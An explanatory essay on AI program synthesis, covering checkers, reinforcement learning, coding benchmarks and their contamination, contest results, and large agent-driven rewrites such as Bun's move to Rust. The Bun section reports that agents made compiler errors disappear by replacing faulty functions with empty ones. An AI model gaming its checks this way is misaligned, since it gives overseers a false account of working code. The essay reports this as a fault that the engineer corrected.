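# Can AI learn to write software better than people, and where would its improvement stop?

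## How machines write programs and learn to do it better

Program synthesis means automatically producing a computer program from a statement of what it must do. Logicians posed the problem in the 1950s, but for decades working systems could write only very short programs or programs in special-purpose languages. Language models, which learn from huge collections of text and code, changed that in the early 2020s. Many systems now also improve with practice. They write code, an automatic check scores it, and the high-scoring attempts guide later ones.

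### One small task

A *program* is a text of exact instructions that a computer can carry out. For example, a program that removes duplicates from a list should turn 3, 1, 3, 2 into 3, 1, 2. It might go through the list in order and copy each item to a second list only if it is not already there.

A *specification* states what the program must do, in words, tests or logic. The instruction "remove the duplicates" leaves open which 3 to keep if a list has two, and a very literal reader could remove both. A test gives the required output for one input. A logical specification covers every list by requiring the output to contain exactly the items that occur in the input, each once, in order of first appearance.

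Drucker and Rabinovich (2025) state the general form of the synthesis problem in *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems*. If S(I, O) means that output O is acceptable for input I, the problem is to determine whether there is a program P such that S(I, P(I)) holds for every input I. The main difficulty is that P must work for every input. If the inputs are lists, for example, they can have any length, so nobody can run P on all of them.

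In practice, a *checker*, which scores candidate programs automatically, stands in for the full specification. It can be a set of tests, a timer, a proof checker (software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument about the code) or another model that reads and grades the code. Tests can let wrong programs through, but they take little effort to write. In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, Cordell Green (1969) observed that a test for a solution is often much easier to write than the program itself. He also suggested that a problem is not well defined until somebody supplies such a test. Nearly all work in the field today depends on checking a program being easier than writing one.

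### One round of the loop

A *language model* is a program that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, to compute how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. To write code, it picks a likely piece, appends it, and repeats. It picks partly at random, so the same request can produce different programs. A *base model* has been trained only on existing text and code, by adjusting its weights to make the actual next piece more probable. That text includes many functions that remove duplicates, some good and some bad, and a base model will imitate either kind.

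Suppose the model writes eight versions of the function and the checker runs each on five tests. Three versions pass all five. Two use a Python shortcut that converts the list to an unordered set, which loses the order. Two others remove only adjacent duplicates, and one crashes on an empty list. The checker gives the three passing versions a score of 1 and the other five a score of 0.

The system may simply keep a good version, such as the fastest of the three that passed, and perhaps ask the model for variations on it. Or it may use the scores for *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes this as learning "through interaction, feedback, and refinement". A simple version of the rule compares each attempt's score with the average, which here is 3/8, or 0.375. Each passing attempt is 0.625 above the average and each failing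 one is 0.375 below it. The training step then changes the model's weights to make passing attempts more probable and failing ones less probable, in proportion to those gaps. After many rounds on many tasks, the model more often writes versions that preserve the order.

Under this rule, a model learns nothing from a task that it never solves. If all eight attempts fail, each one's score equals the average, so the weights do not change.

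Because attempts vary, researchers often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that gets a task right 1% of the time has a pass@100 of about 63%. That figure overstates the model's practical ability unless the checker can pick out a correct program from the hundred.

A model on its own only produces text. An *agent* is a model that works in steps with tools such as an editor and a command line. For example, it writes a function, runs it on an empty list, reads the error message and fixes the fault. The *scaffold* is the software that makes this possible, including the prompts, tools, memory and control loop. Scaffolds affect results more than newcomers tend to expect. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the share of a set of real bug-fixing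 tasks GPT-4 solved ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold built around retrieving relevant text to 28.3% with a better one.

### Three places to store an improvement

A successful round of the loop can improve the program it produces, the model's weights, or the scaffold.

A program that removes duplicates from a list of 10,000 different items makes about 50 million comparisons if it searches its list of results for every new item. If it also keeps a lookup table of the items it has already encountered, it needs only about 10,000 lookups. Once a model finds the second version, anyone can copy it and run it for years without any AI. But finding it doesn't improve the model, which will be no better at writing the next program, such as a function that merges two lists. This kind of gain is also limited, because a correct program has to read every item at least once and so can't make fewer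 than 10,000 reads.

Reinforcement learning stores the improvement in the model's weights, so it can carry over to tasks the model never practiced. Training takes far more computation than searching for one function, and the result is hard to inspect because the weights contain no readable line for a rule such as preserving order. The model also learns any bad habits that the checker rewarded.

An improvement to the scaffold might be an instruction telling the agent to test its code on an empty list, or a new tool that times code. People can read the change, undo it and often move it to another model. It can also carry over to new tasks, but it relies on abilities already in the model's weights.

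"AI improves its own code" could describe any of the three cases, and each is evidence for something different. A faster function shows that a search succeeded, but not whether anything learned to program. Only a change to the weights or the scaffold alters the system that makes the proposals, so only then can one round make the next one better across new tasks. Scores are hard to interpret for the same reason: if a company releases a new model inside a new scaffold, the headline number does not separate their effects. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, which complicates any comparison across that date.

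The boundaries are not strict, because good programs can become training data that changes a model's weights, or they can be stored in an agent's memory as examples to build on.

### From Church's problem to AlphaCode

The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957, at a summer institute at Cornell University. He asked for a way to take a specification written in a suitable logical language and either find equations for a circuit that satisfies it or determine that no such circuit exists. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved a restricted version in 1969. As Drucker and Rabinovich explain, the method turns the specification into an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and then turns the automaton into an endless game. One player chooses the inputs and the other the outputs, and the output player wins if the specification holds. A winning strategy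 for the output player is the wanted program, and an algorithm can always determine whether one exists and, if so, build it.

It is a complete solution for a narrow class of problems. The specifications must fit one particular logic, and the resulting machines have finite memory. This excludes removing duplicates from lists of arbitrary numbers, because the program has to remember every number it has seen.

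In the same year, Green, at the Stanford Research Institute, used a theorem prover called QA3 to write ordinary programs. He gave it axioms for part of the programming language LISP and a relation R(x, y), true when y is an acceptable output for x, and had it try to prove that for every x there is a y with R(x, y). QA3's proofs were constructive, meaning they proved that something exists by constructing it, so the finished proof contained a program for computing y from x. QA3 could also check a single answer by proving R(a, b) for two given lists, or verify a human-written program g by proving R(x, g(x)) for every x.

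QA3 wrote a program that puts a pair of numbers in order. At first it could not find a program to sort a whole list in a reasonable time, although Green had found a proof by hand. It succeeded after he reformulated the axioms. The user still had to name the function, fix its number of arguments and formulate the induction step, and the sorting program relied on a merging function that Green had already described. Programs from this method are correct by construction, relative to R, but a human did much of the thinking, and QA3 did not learn from practice.

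People then called this sort of work "automatic programming", and in 1985 the software engineer David Parnas pointed out that the meaning of the phrase kept changing. In the 1940s it referred to a machine that punched the right holes in paper tape when the programmer typed a short code. Later it covered the translation of languages such as Fortran. In his view, it had always been a flattering name for programming in a higher-level language than the one programmers had at the time. His criticism still partly applies, because someone who asks a model in careful English for a function that goes through a list and skips repeats has more or less written the program already.

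Parnas's argument is harder to apply to programming contests, because a contest problem describes the answer wanted and leaves the method to the competitor. AlphaCode, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, was the first system to reach a competitive level in these contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes training a language model on 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, and then on past contest problems. For each new problem, the system generated up to millions of programs and discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement. It then clustered the remaining programs and submitted at most ten.

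AlphaCode ranked on average within the top 54.3%, roughly the middle of the field, in ten simulated contests with more than 5,000 participants each. Its estimated rating was higher than that of 72% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. Both comparisons are with people who choose to enter programming contests. AlphaCode also solved 34.2% of the problems in a separate held-out set.

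Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was less impressed by the method. In *A short comment on AlphaCode*, he noted that AlphaCode needed a million samples per problem to solve 34% of problems with programs of about 20 lines. He reasoned that if the number of samples grows exponentially with length, a 200-line program might need 10⁶⁰ samples. He added that the filtering depended entirely on having example inputs and outputs.

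The dependence on examples is real, and it is another form of the dependence on a checker. The chance of getting a program right falls exponentially with its length, but this problem shrinks very quickly as the model's weights improve. One success in a million on a 20-line program corresponds to about even odds on each line. At 99.9% per line, a 200-line program comes out right about four times in five. An agent that tests each part as it goes also does not need to get the whole program right in one attempt.

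### A test on real repairs: SWE-bench Verified

Contest problems are short and self-contained, whereas much everyday programming changes existing code. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests this kind of work. Each task starts from an issue, meaning a bug report or a request, that a human has already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix, and must edit the files. Hidden tests then check the edit. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they show whether the edit resolves the issue. Others passed both before and after, so they catch edits that break something else. A task counts as solved only if all the tests pass. If the function for removing duplicates belonged to such a project and scrambled the order of the items, the issue would describe the scrambling,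 one group of tests would check the order, and the other would check the neighbouring functions.

SWE-bench Verified is a screened selection of 500 of these tasks. OpenAI had 93 developers check 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any of them was enough to remove it, which eliminated 68.3%. Most of the remaining tasks are small. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, counted 231 from a single project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain, of Epoch AI, call the benchmark one of the best public tests of coding agents, but consider it limited by its focus on simple bug fixes in familiar repositories. A score of 80% on these repairs therefore doesn't mean that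 a system can do 80% of a software engineer's job.

OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and the best result had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites leaked answers and faulty tests as main reasons. The projects are public, so their fixes end up in training data. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues more broadly that no ranking deserves trust without a published audit of its tasks and tests.

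The benchmark keeps some value for experiments that change only the scaffold. Whatever the weights have memorised is present both before and after the change, so memory explains less of the difference between the two scores than it does of either score alone. (It may explain some of it, since a better scaffold could also help a model make use of what it remembers.)

A rising score on a test like this leaves two questions open. The first is whether the system writes better programs than its own earlier version, a typical programmer, or the best programmer with plenty of time, and for which kinds of program. The second is what would stop the score from rising, and whether that would be the checker, the training method, the cost, or some limit that applies to every programmer, human or machine.

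## What it means to write software better than people

The claim that AI writes better software than people can mean at least six things. A system may solve harder problems, including some that a person could not solve. Its programs may run faster or produce better results by some other measure, such as shorter delivery routes. It may work faster, or cost less. It may be more reliable, so that it rarely fails at a kind of task it can usually do. Or it may be better at choosing what to build, for example by noticing that a manager who wants a program to remove duplicate customer records needs to stop two departments from entering the same customer twice.

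The claim also has to specify which people the AI is compared with. Beating the median professional programmer is much easier than beating the best individual in the world, who may lose to a good team with several months to work. The result also depends on the time allowed, since a program that beats anything an expert can write in four hours may be worse than what the same expert would write in two weeks.

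Programming contests are the cleanest test of the first three claims because everyone gets the same problem, deadline and automatic judge. In a live contest the problem is also new, so a model cannot have memorized the answer, unlike some of the repairs in SWE-bench Verified, which models had memorized.

### ALE-Agent's win at AHC058

A system can be better than people at writing software in one sense but not in others, as a contest in December 2025 shows. Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, entered an agent called ALE-Agent in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 (AHC058), run by the Japanese contest site AtCoder. AtCoder's heuristic contests set optimization problems that would take too much computation to solve perfectly, so a program earns points for the quality of its answer. In AHC058, some machines made apples, other machines built those machines, and so on. The program had to decide which machines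 to upgrade, and in what order, over 500 steps.

ALE-Agent finished ahead of all 804 human participants in the four-hour contest. Its program first built a plan with a greedy method, which always takes the step that looks best at the moment. It then refined the plan by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, but also accepts some that make the plan worse so that it doesn't get stuck on one that no small change could improve. The organizers had expected this general approach, but not the agent's version of annealing, which could also rebuild large parts of the plan at once. Hiroomi Nochide wrote the problem and had thought it would be hard for language models. He was stunned by the result, though he still judged that people had done better on the greedy part.

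ALE-Agent produced the best-scoring program, but it made 4,773 calls to two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the total cost was about $1,300, or $325 an hour. Most employers pay programmers less than that, although a company might pay that much for the best one out of 800.

It was also less reliable than the top humans. The rating Sakana AI calculated for the agent across its contests would place it only 66th among active users. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) gives its earlier places as 8th to 53rd, but this omits a 154th place in 2025 that appears in Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. The rating probably understates the version that won, because it includes results from older versions built on weaker models. But one win does not show that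 this version would win regularly.

The short deadline helped the agent. Sakana AI estimates that a person can revise a program at most a dozen times in four hours, while an AI can make about 100 revisions. The 2025 version did well in four-hour contests but struggled in two-week ones. It sometimes failed to fix its own bugs, and it kept working on parts of the code that hardly affected the score.

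### The AtCoder World Tour Finals

AtCoder's annual World Tour Finals are a harder test, because the site invites only 12 top-ranked programmers to each of the two divisions. The heuristic division uses the same kind of problem as AHC058. Problems in the algorithm division have exact answers, and a program earns points only if it answers the judge's tests correctly within a time limit. The code is often short, and the hard part is finding a method that is fast enough. For example, on a very long list, the slow program for removing duplicates would run out of time, while the one with a lookup table would pass.

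In 2025 OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic division only. Its models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The model led for most of the ten hours, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho who once worked at OpenAI, overtook it. He scored about 1.81 trillion points to the model's roughly 1.65 trillion, a margin of around 9.5% according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel*. The model finished second.

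In 2026 OpenAI's system won both divisions easily. For the two-day heuristic division, the organizers had chosen a single problem that they thought would suit humans. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, contestants could submit as often as every five minutes, with a break overnight. The final ranking used new test inputs, so tuning a program to the inputs behind the provisional scores was pointless.

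In *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, the Korean data journalist 안 describes a contest problem in which contestants had to arrange mirrors, beam splitters and absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 grid to produce light at 100 given levels of brightness. They could change parts at most 200 times, which was too few to rebuild the layout for each level, so they needed one layout that could produce many levels with few changes.

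A human briefly overtook the AI on the second day. The AI finished close to the maximum of 50 billion points, with about seven times the best human score. That ratio depends on the scoring formula, so it does not mean that the program was seven times as good in any ordinary sense. Dębiak's estimate is easier to interpret. He guessed, when Understanding AI asked him, that people would have drawn level only after several more days of work, if not longer, and he warned against taking the figure as exact. If he is right, the system beat the best individuals over two days, but the same people might have matched its score with a week or two. (The system might also have improved with more time, though not by much on a problem where it was already near the maximum.)

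The algorithm division lasted seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five problems, A to E, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. Time only breaks ties, and each wrong attempt adds five minutes. OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300. The best human scored 4,300, the total for A, B and D, since no human solved C or E.

A Chinese contestant, jiangly, solved problem A before the system did. The system needed about three hours for D and nearly six for E, where its first five attempts were wrong. Dębiak saw this as a change in kind, because earlier systems either solved a problem quickly or could not solve it, while this one kept working on a problem for hours and then solved it.

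The best account of the system comes from Borys Minaiev, a former world champion in university contests who works on reasoning models at OpenAI. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), he describes a model comparable to GPT-5.6 inside a small scaffold designed to use more computation during the contest. The system had no internet access, and it had typically solved everything in under an hour on problems from earlier contests. Minaiev said that six months before the finals OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems. He gave no figure for the computation used, so the cost of running the system is unclear.

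### University teams and the ICPC

In the AtCoder finals, the machine competes against individuals. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer for five hours and try to solve 12 algorithm problems. A solution counts only if it passes every hidden test.

At the 2025 ICPC World Finals in Baku, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best of the 139 teams, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 and would have ranked second. Both AI systems solved problem C, which no team solved. The systems ran under ICPC rules and supervision, though not alongside the teams (VentureBeat, *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*). OpenAI's system had the same problem documents and the same five hours as the students. GPT-5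 solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission.

The Baku results came from a single day. *LiveOIBench* covered a larger set of contests, comparing 34 models with the real contestants in recent programming olympiads for school students. GPT-5, which had solved as many problems as the best university team in Baku, was the best of these models and beat most of the students on average, but it did not reach the level of the top medallists. It worked under different conditions in the two tests, including different chances to retry, which may explain part of the gap. Both results are also old for this field. The Baku finals are still the latest ICPC World Finals with AI results to compare, and ICPC scheduled the 2026 finals for November 15–20 in Dubai.

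### IOI 2026 and GenCorrect

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the main world programming contest for school students. Nearly 400 students from more than 90 countries and regions competed in Tashkent in August 2026, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). The winner, Xu Qiwen from Nanjing, scored 498.27 points out of 600. An NVIDIA system that attempted the same problems during the contest, but outside the official ranking, scored 535.4. A gold medal, which goes to about one contestant in twelve, required 361.12.

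Unlike OpenAI, NVIDIA's researchers explained how their system works, in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026). They started from NVIDIA's own general model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion weights, and collected 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and from online programming sites. For the contest version, they trained Nemotron to imitate solutions written by another company's model, GLM-5.2, including the reasoning that led to them. They did not use reinforcement learning on contest problems for this model because it would have needed more computation than they had.

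The trained model scored on average 59.4% of the points in a single attempt at the previous year's olympiad, IOI 2025. Its teacher, GLM-5.2, scored 66.0%. NVIDIA's researchers then stored the trained model's weights at lower precision so that the system could make many more attempts before the deadline. This cut the single-attempt score to 52.8% but let the model write 3.7 times as much text in the same time.

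That trade made sense because of GenCorrect, the procedure that ran during the contest. The IOI splits each problem into subtasks with their own points, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. GenCorrect uses these in five rounds of ten:

1. The model writes up to 200 candidate programs for a problem.
2. Software discards invalid ones, groups the rest by similarity and picks one from each of ten groups, so that the submissions differ from one another.
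3. The judge returns a score for each subtask.
4. In the next round, the model receives the best score so far on every subtask, along with three earlier programs. The software chooses these to preserve what already works, address what is missing and keep some variety.

For the last round of the live contest, the researchers raised the number of candidates to 1,000. The model also wrote its own test inputs and a scoring script, and the system submitted the ten highest-ranked candidates.

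In tests on IOI 2025, GenCorrect supplied more than a third of each model's final score. An earlier version of the model averaged about 304 points with a single attempt per problem, 344 after one round of GenCorrect and 502 after five. A much smaller model, which uses only 3 billion of its weights at a time, scored 130 before any special training, 291 after imitation and reinforcement learning, and 468 with GenCorrect. Both models scored well below that year's gold threshold of 438.3 on single attempts and passed it only with GenCorrect.

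The lead over Xu was also less secure than the lead over the gold threshold. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the standard version of GenCorrect five more times on the 2026 problems. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with a mean of 521.72. All five would have won gold, but the lowest would have been just below Xu's score. Xu was the best of an extremely strong field but is a school student, so the AtCoder finals are better evidence of how AI compares with the best programmers in the world.

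### Speed on a single problem

Contests mostly measure what people finish before a deadline, and a machine that works on one problem can look faster than it is when compared with a person who has to solve seven. In November 2026, a Chinese technology magazine gave AI models a problem from a two-hour Codeforces contest that only one of 519 entrants had solved. NetEase's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15 and a half. The human had solved the problem 109 minutes into the contest, including any time spent on other problems.

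But for most of those 109 minutes he was working on other problems. He solved an easier version of this one at minute 70 and then spent 39 minutes on the full version, so a fairer estimate is that GPT-6.2 Astra was about three times as fast. Even that slightly overstates his speed, since the easier version had given him a start. The magazine checked the two programs against a slow but certain method on thousands of small cases. On large inputs it could check only that the two programs agreed.

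Claude Opus 5.5 returned no program. After seven and a half minutes, it tried to run a small script to test its guess about the winning rule, but the magazine had switched off its tools. Testing a guess before relying on it is good programming practice, but here it led Claude to fail the problem, so a result like this depends on the scaffold as much as on the model. On an easier problem from the same contest, all three models returned correct programs within ten minutes.

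### From contests to other programming

One objection is that contests leave out most of what programmers do. The problem statement is short and exact, so nobody has to find out what a customer wants. An automatic judge decides whether the program is good, and nobody has to understand or change the code a year later. AI systems and people also get the same amount of time but not the same amount of computation. NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 processors during the IOI. Running all of them for the full ten hours, at an assumed price of $3 an hour each, would have cost about $23,000. Ficek and colleagues present their result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources.

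One reply is that the restrictions apply to the human contestants too. They read the same short statements and submit to the same judge, and nobody maintains their code either. Many have trained for years on this kind of problem, so the format hardly disadvantages them. This is a good reply to the objection that the machines won only because the task was artificial, since it was just as artificial for the people who lost. The reply doesn't cover the difference in computation between the two sides, but that difference matters mainly for the claim about cost. The number of processors used to write a program is irrelevant to judging which program is better.

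Still, a rule that applies to both people and machines can help one more than the other. A human contestant gets the same feedback from the judge as a model does, but can't write 200 programs in response to it. How much the model gains may depend on how informative that feedback is. Ficek and colleagues also tried GenCorrect on the 12 problems of ICPC 2025, where the judge reports only whether a program passed. Their larger model solved 9.0 problems after the first round and 9.6 after the second, then stopped improving. On the IOI, which scores subtasks separately, the same model kept improving and gained 158 points over five rounds. The researchers suggest that a bare pass or fail contains too little information to guide further attempts, though the model also started closer to full marks on the ICPC problems, which may explain some of the difference. The machine's advantage should therefore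 shrink where feedback is poor, as it may be in ordinary work, where a user might send only a vague complaint three weeks later.

The reply also leaves open whether the skill transfers to other work. An employer can reasonably assume that an olympiad medallist can also read an unclear email and ask what it means, because people who can win medals can nearly always do that too, but nobody can assume the same of a model. The evidence from the contests is mixed. OpenAI says it did not train its systems specially for these competitions, and its ICPC entry was a group of general reasoning models, which suggests the ability is part of a broader one. But NVIDIA's system was trained for contests and tuned on the previous year's olympiad, and Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for other kinds of programming.

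## Large software that has to last

A contest program is finished once the judge accepts it, but a billing system may run for 20 years, and people who didn't write it will have to change it many times. If a shop adds a function to its billing system to remove duplicate customer records, the function can pass every test and still be a bad addition.

The new function may lack *maintainability*, which means that a programmer who did not write it can change it safely and with reasonable effort. It may not fit the system around it, for instance if its rules for matching names and addresses differ slightly from those in the shop's existing code. It may lack *security*, which is protection against people who try to make a program do what its owner forbids, such as wiping a stranger's record. Or it may not do what the users need. For example, if a father and son share a name and an address, the shop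 wants to keep both records.

These qualities are hard to score automatically. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Fred Brooks and Peter Naur argued that most of the difficulty of software lies in achieving them, and that better ways of writing code would not remove it.

### Brooks's limit on better tools

Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, divided the difficulties of software into two kinds in "No Silver Bullet" (1986). Essential difficulties belong to the problem itself, and accidental ones come from the tools. Having to free each piece of memory by hand is accidental, because some languages do it automatically, while deciding what should happen when two customers share a name is essential in any language. He thought the essential difficulties were much harder, and called syntax errors "fuzz compared to the conceptual errors in most systems". He predicted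 that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

If a share *a* of all the work is accidental and a tool reduces that part to nothing, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least 0.9. In an earlier book, Brooks advised managers to allow only a sixth of a project's time for writing code. A tool that wrote all the code instantly would then make the project just 1.2 times as fast. But he gave half the time to testing, and agents now do much of that too. If they reduced both parts to nothing, only the third he set aside for planning would remain, and the project would go three times as fast.

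In *Let's talk about LLMs*, a web developer argues that this reasoning holds for language models. The developer spends most of their working time talking to people who want software, finding out what they need, writing a first specification and reviewing the results, so writing code faster would help little. According to the essay, Brooks's argument assumes that the distinction between essential and accidental work is real and that accidental work is less than nine-tenths of the total.

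The argument also has a third premise, that the tool doesn't help with the essential work. This was true of a new programming language, but it may not be true of a model that can question a customer, draft a specification and build several prototypes for the customer to try. Brooks considered rapid prototyping one of the few promising ways to reduce the essential difficulty, because people often can't say what they want until they have used a version of it. The argument therefore limits the gain from writing code faster, but how much it limits the gain from AI depends on how well AI does the essential work.

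### Bun in 11 days

In July 2025, MIT's *Can AI really code?* listed large codebases as a serious weakness of AI models. Ten months later, one engineer used a model to translate a codebase of 535,496 lines.

The program was Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer. Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because some code freed memory too early, twice or never. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such errors before the program can run. But Sumner estimated in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers who already knew the code about a year, during which they could not have improved Bun.

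Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy translated a piece of code, at least two others checked the translation for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the translator's reasons for it, and were told to assume it was wrong.

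None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Then they worked through Bun's tests, cutting the number of test files with failures from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the process and correcting the instructions when something went wrong. At one point, for example, the agents were making errors disappear by replacing faulty functions with empty ones.

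He merged the result into Bun's main codebase on May 14, 2026, after every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. On one platform, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, which is probably much less than three engineers' pay for a year.

The new version also seems to be better than the old one. It fixes 128 bugs and is 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's benchmarks. After he bundled the same project 2,000 times, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. Some of these gains came from work the team did after the merge, so the 11 days do not include all the work needed for a release.

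The tests also missed some bugs. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and failed after it, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always runs the code inside its brackets. The Rust counterpart that Claude chose is left out of the released version, along with the code inside it. In one place, that code added a file to a list that Bun needed for reloading web pages, so the bug appeared only in the released version.

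Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a stake in the story. The strongest support for it is that Anthropic has used the Rust version in its own coding product since June, and few users noticed the change.

### GitHub's slower rewrite

GitHub's rewrite was less dramatic and probably easier for other companies to copy. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, led the translation of the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. The new version has more than 800,000 lines. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) states that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents.

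Toub's team replaced one component at a time, rather than everything at once as Sumner had, so old and new code had to work together. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the job took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before they go in. Both people and automatic tests checked the code. The team released 135 versions of the product during the rewrite, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). The models cost around $120,000, and Toub spent roughly three weeks of his own time. He estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

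Both engineers' estimates imply a labour saving of well over tenfold, though neither had a second team do the job by hand for comparison. A saving that large fits Brooks's formula well. Bun's developers had already spent five years deciding what Bun should do, and a translation keeps those decisions. Almost all the remaining work was accidental, so *a* was close to 1.

### Why a translation is an easy case

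A translator can answer nearly any question about what the new program should do by running the old one, such as what should happen if a file has an odd number of bytes. The old program is a specification that covers every input. It is also a checker, because anyone can compare its output with the new program's. Bun had the further advantage that its tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without translation.

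Julien Danjou, whose company sells tools for programmers, insists that porting software is different from starting again. Old code contains years of fixes for odd cases that nobody remembers. Starting again loses those fixes, but a port keeps them because it reproduces the same behaviour in another language. Danjou's *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust* describes moving his company's command-line tool to Rust in more than forty pull requests. A model wrote most of the code, and Danjou says he can't write Rust himself.

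The safety of a port depends on how thoroughly the new program is compared with the old one. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss behaviour that nobody has written down. This happened to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, when it used agents to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for websites. *Let's talk about LLMs* reports that agents reviewed the code and other agents answered the reviews, but the first public release had security holes and could not run the basic example application that comes with Next.js.

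The cause was the choice of tests. The developers chose the features for the new version and copied only the tests for those features. They left out tests that the makers of Next.js had added over the years after particular failures. Some of these checked that the site refuses requests when a security component is missing or broken. A program that lets everyone in can still pass the feature tests, because they check only that the right people can get in.

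The evidence is thinner when there is no old program to work from. Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, reports that the company Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser, with more than a million lines of code, in about a week. The browser could display real pages, with faults, and used existing components, including parts of Servo, an open-source browser engine. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, called the code "a tangle of spaghetti" and thought its design could never support a real browser engine. He wanted much more human direction, though he did not oppose using AI for the task.

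Stronger models have since attempted something harder. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working operating system. It starts up on a laptop, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists its parts, which include disk and network drivers, a login screen and an installer. That is a lot of working software for eight days, and it shows that a model can make many design decisions without an old program to copy. But textbooks and public code explain in detail what an operating system has to do. This one is also a prototype without customers, and the fact that it starts up doesn't show how hard its code will be to change next year.

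### Naur's theory of the program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur wrote about how hard programs are to change in his essay "Programming as Theory Building" (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is an understanding in the programmers' minds, which he called a theory. Programmers who have it can explain how each part of the program relates to the world outside and why that part has the form it has. They can also see where a requested change belongs. Naur thought that no text or documentation could fully contain this understanding. He said a program "dies" when the team that understands it breaks up, even if customers go on using it.

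His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. One group wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group had the program's full text, good documentation and advice from the first group, but it kept proposing additions that would have spoiled the program's structure and ignored what that structure could already do. The first group spotted this immediately and found simple solutions within the structure. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without the first group's guidance, the original structure was still visible but no longer helped much.

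An agent is in much the same position as the second group. It can read all the code and the record of past changes far faster than any newcomer. But it usually starts a new session without remembering why it made its earlier choices, and nobody has written down most of the human developers' reasons for theirs.

Naur's first premise, that this understanding exists and is valuable, has good support. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had outside programmers resolve a few issues in its own code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The sample was tiny, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss, since the outsiders were skilled and could read the same code.

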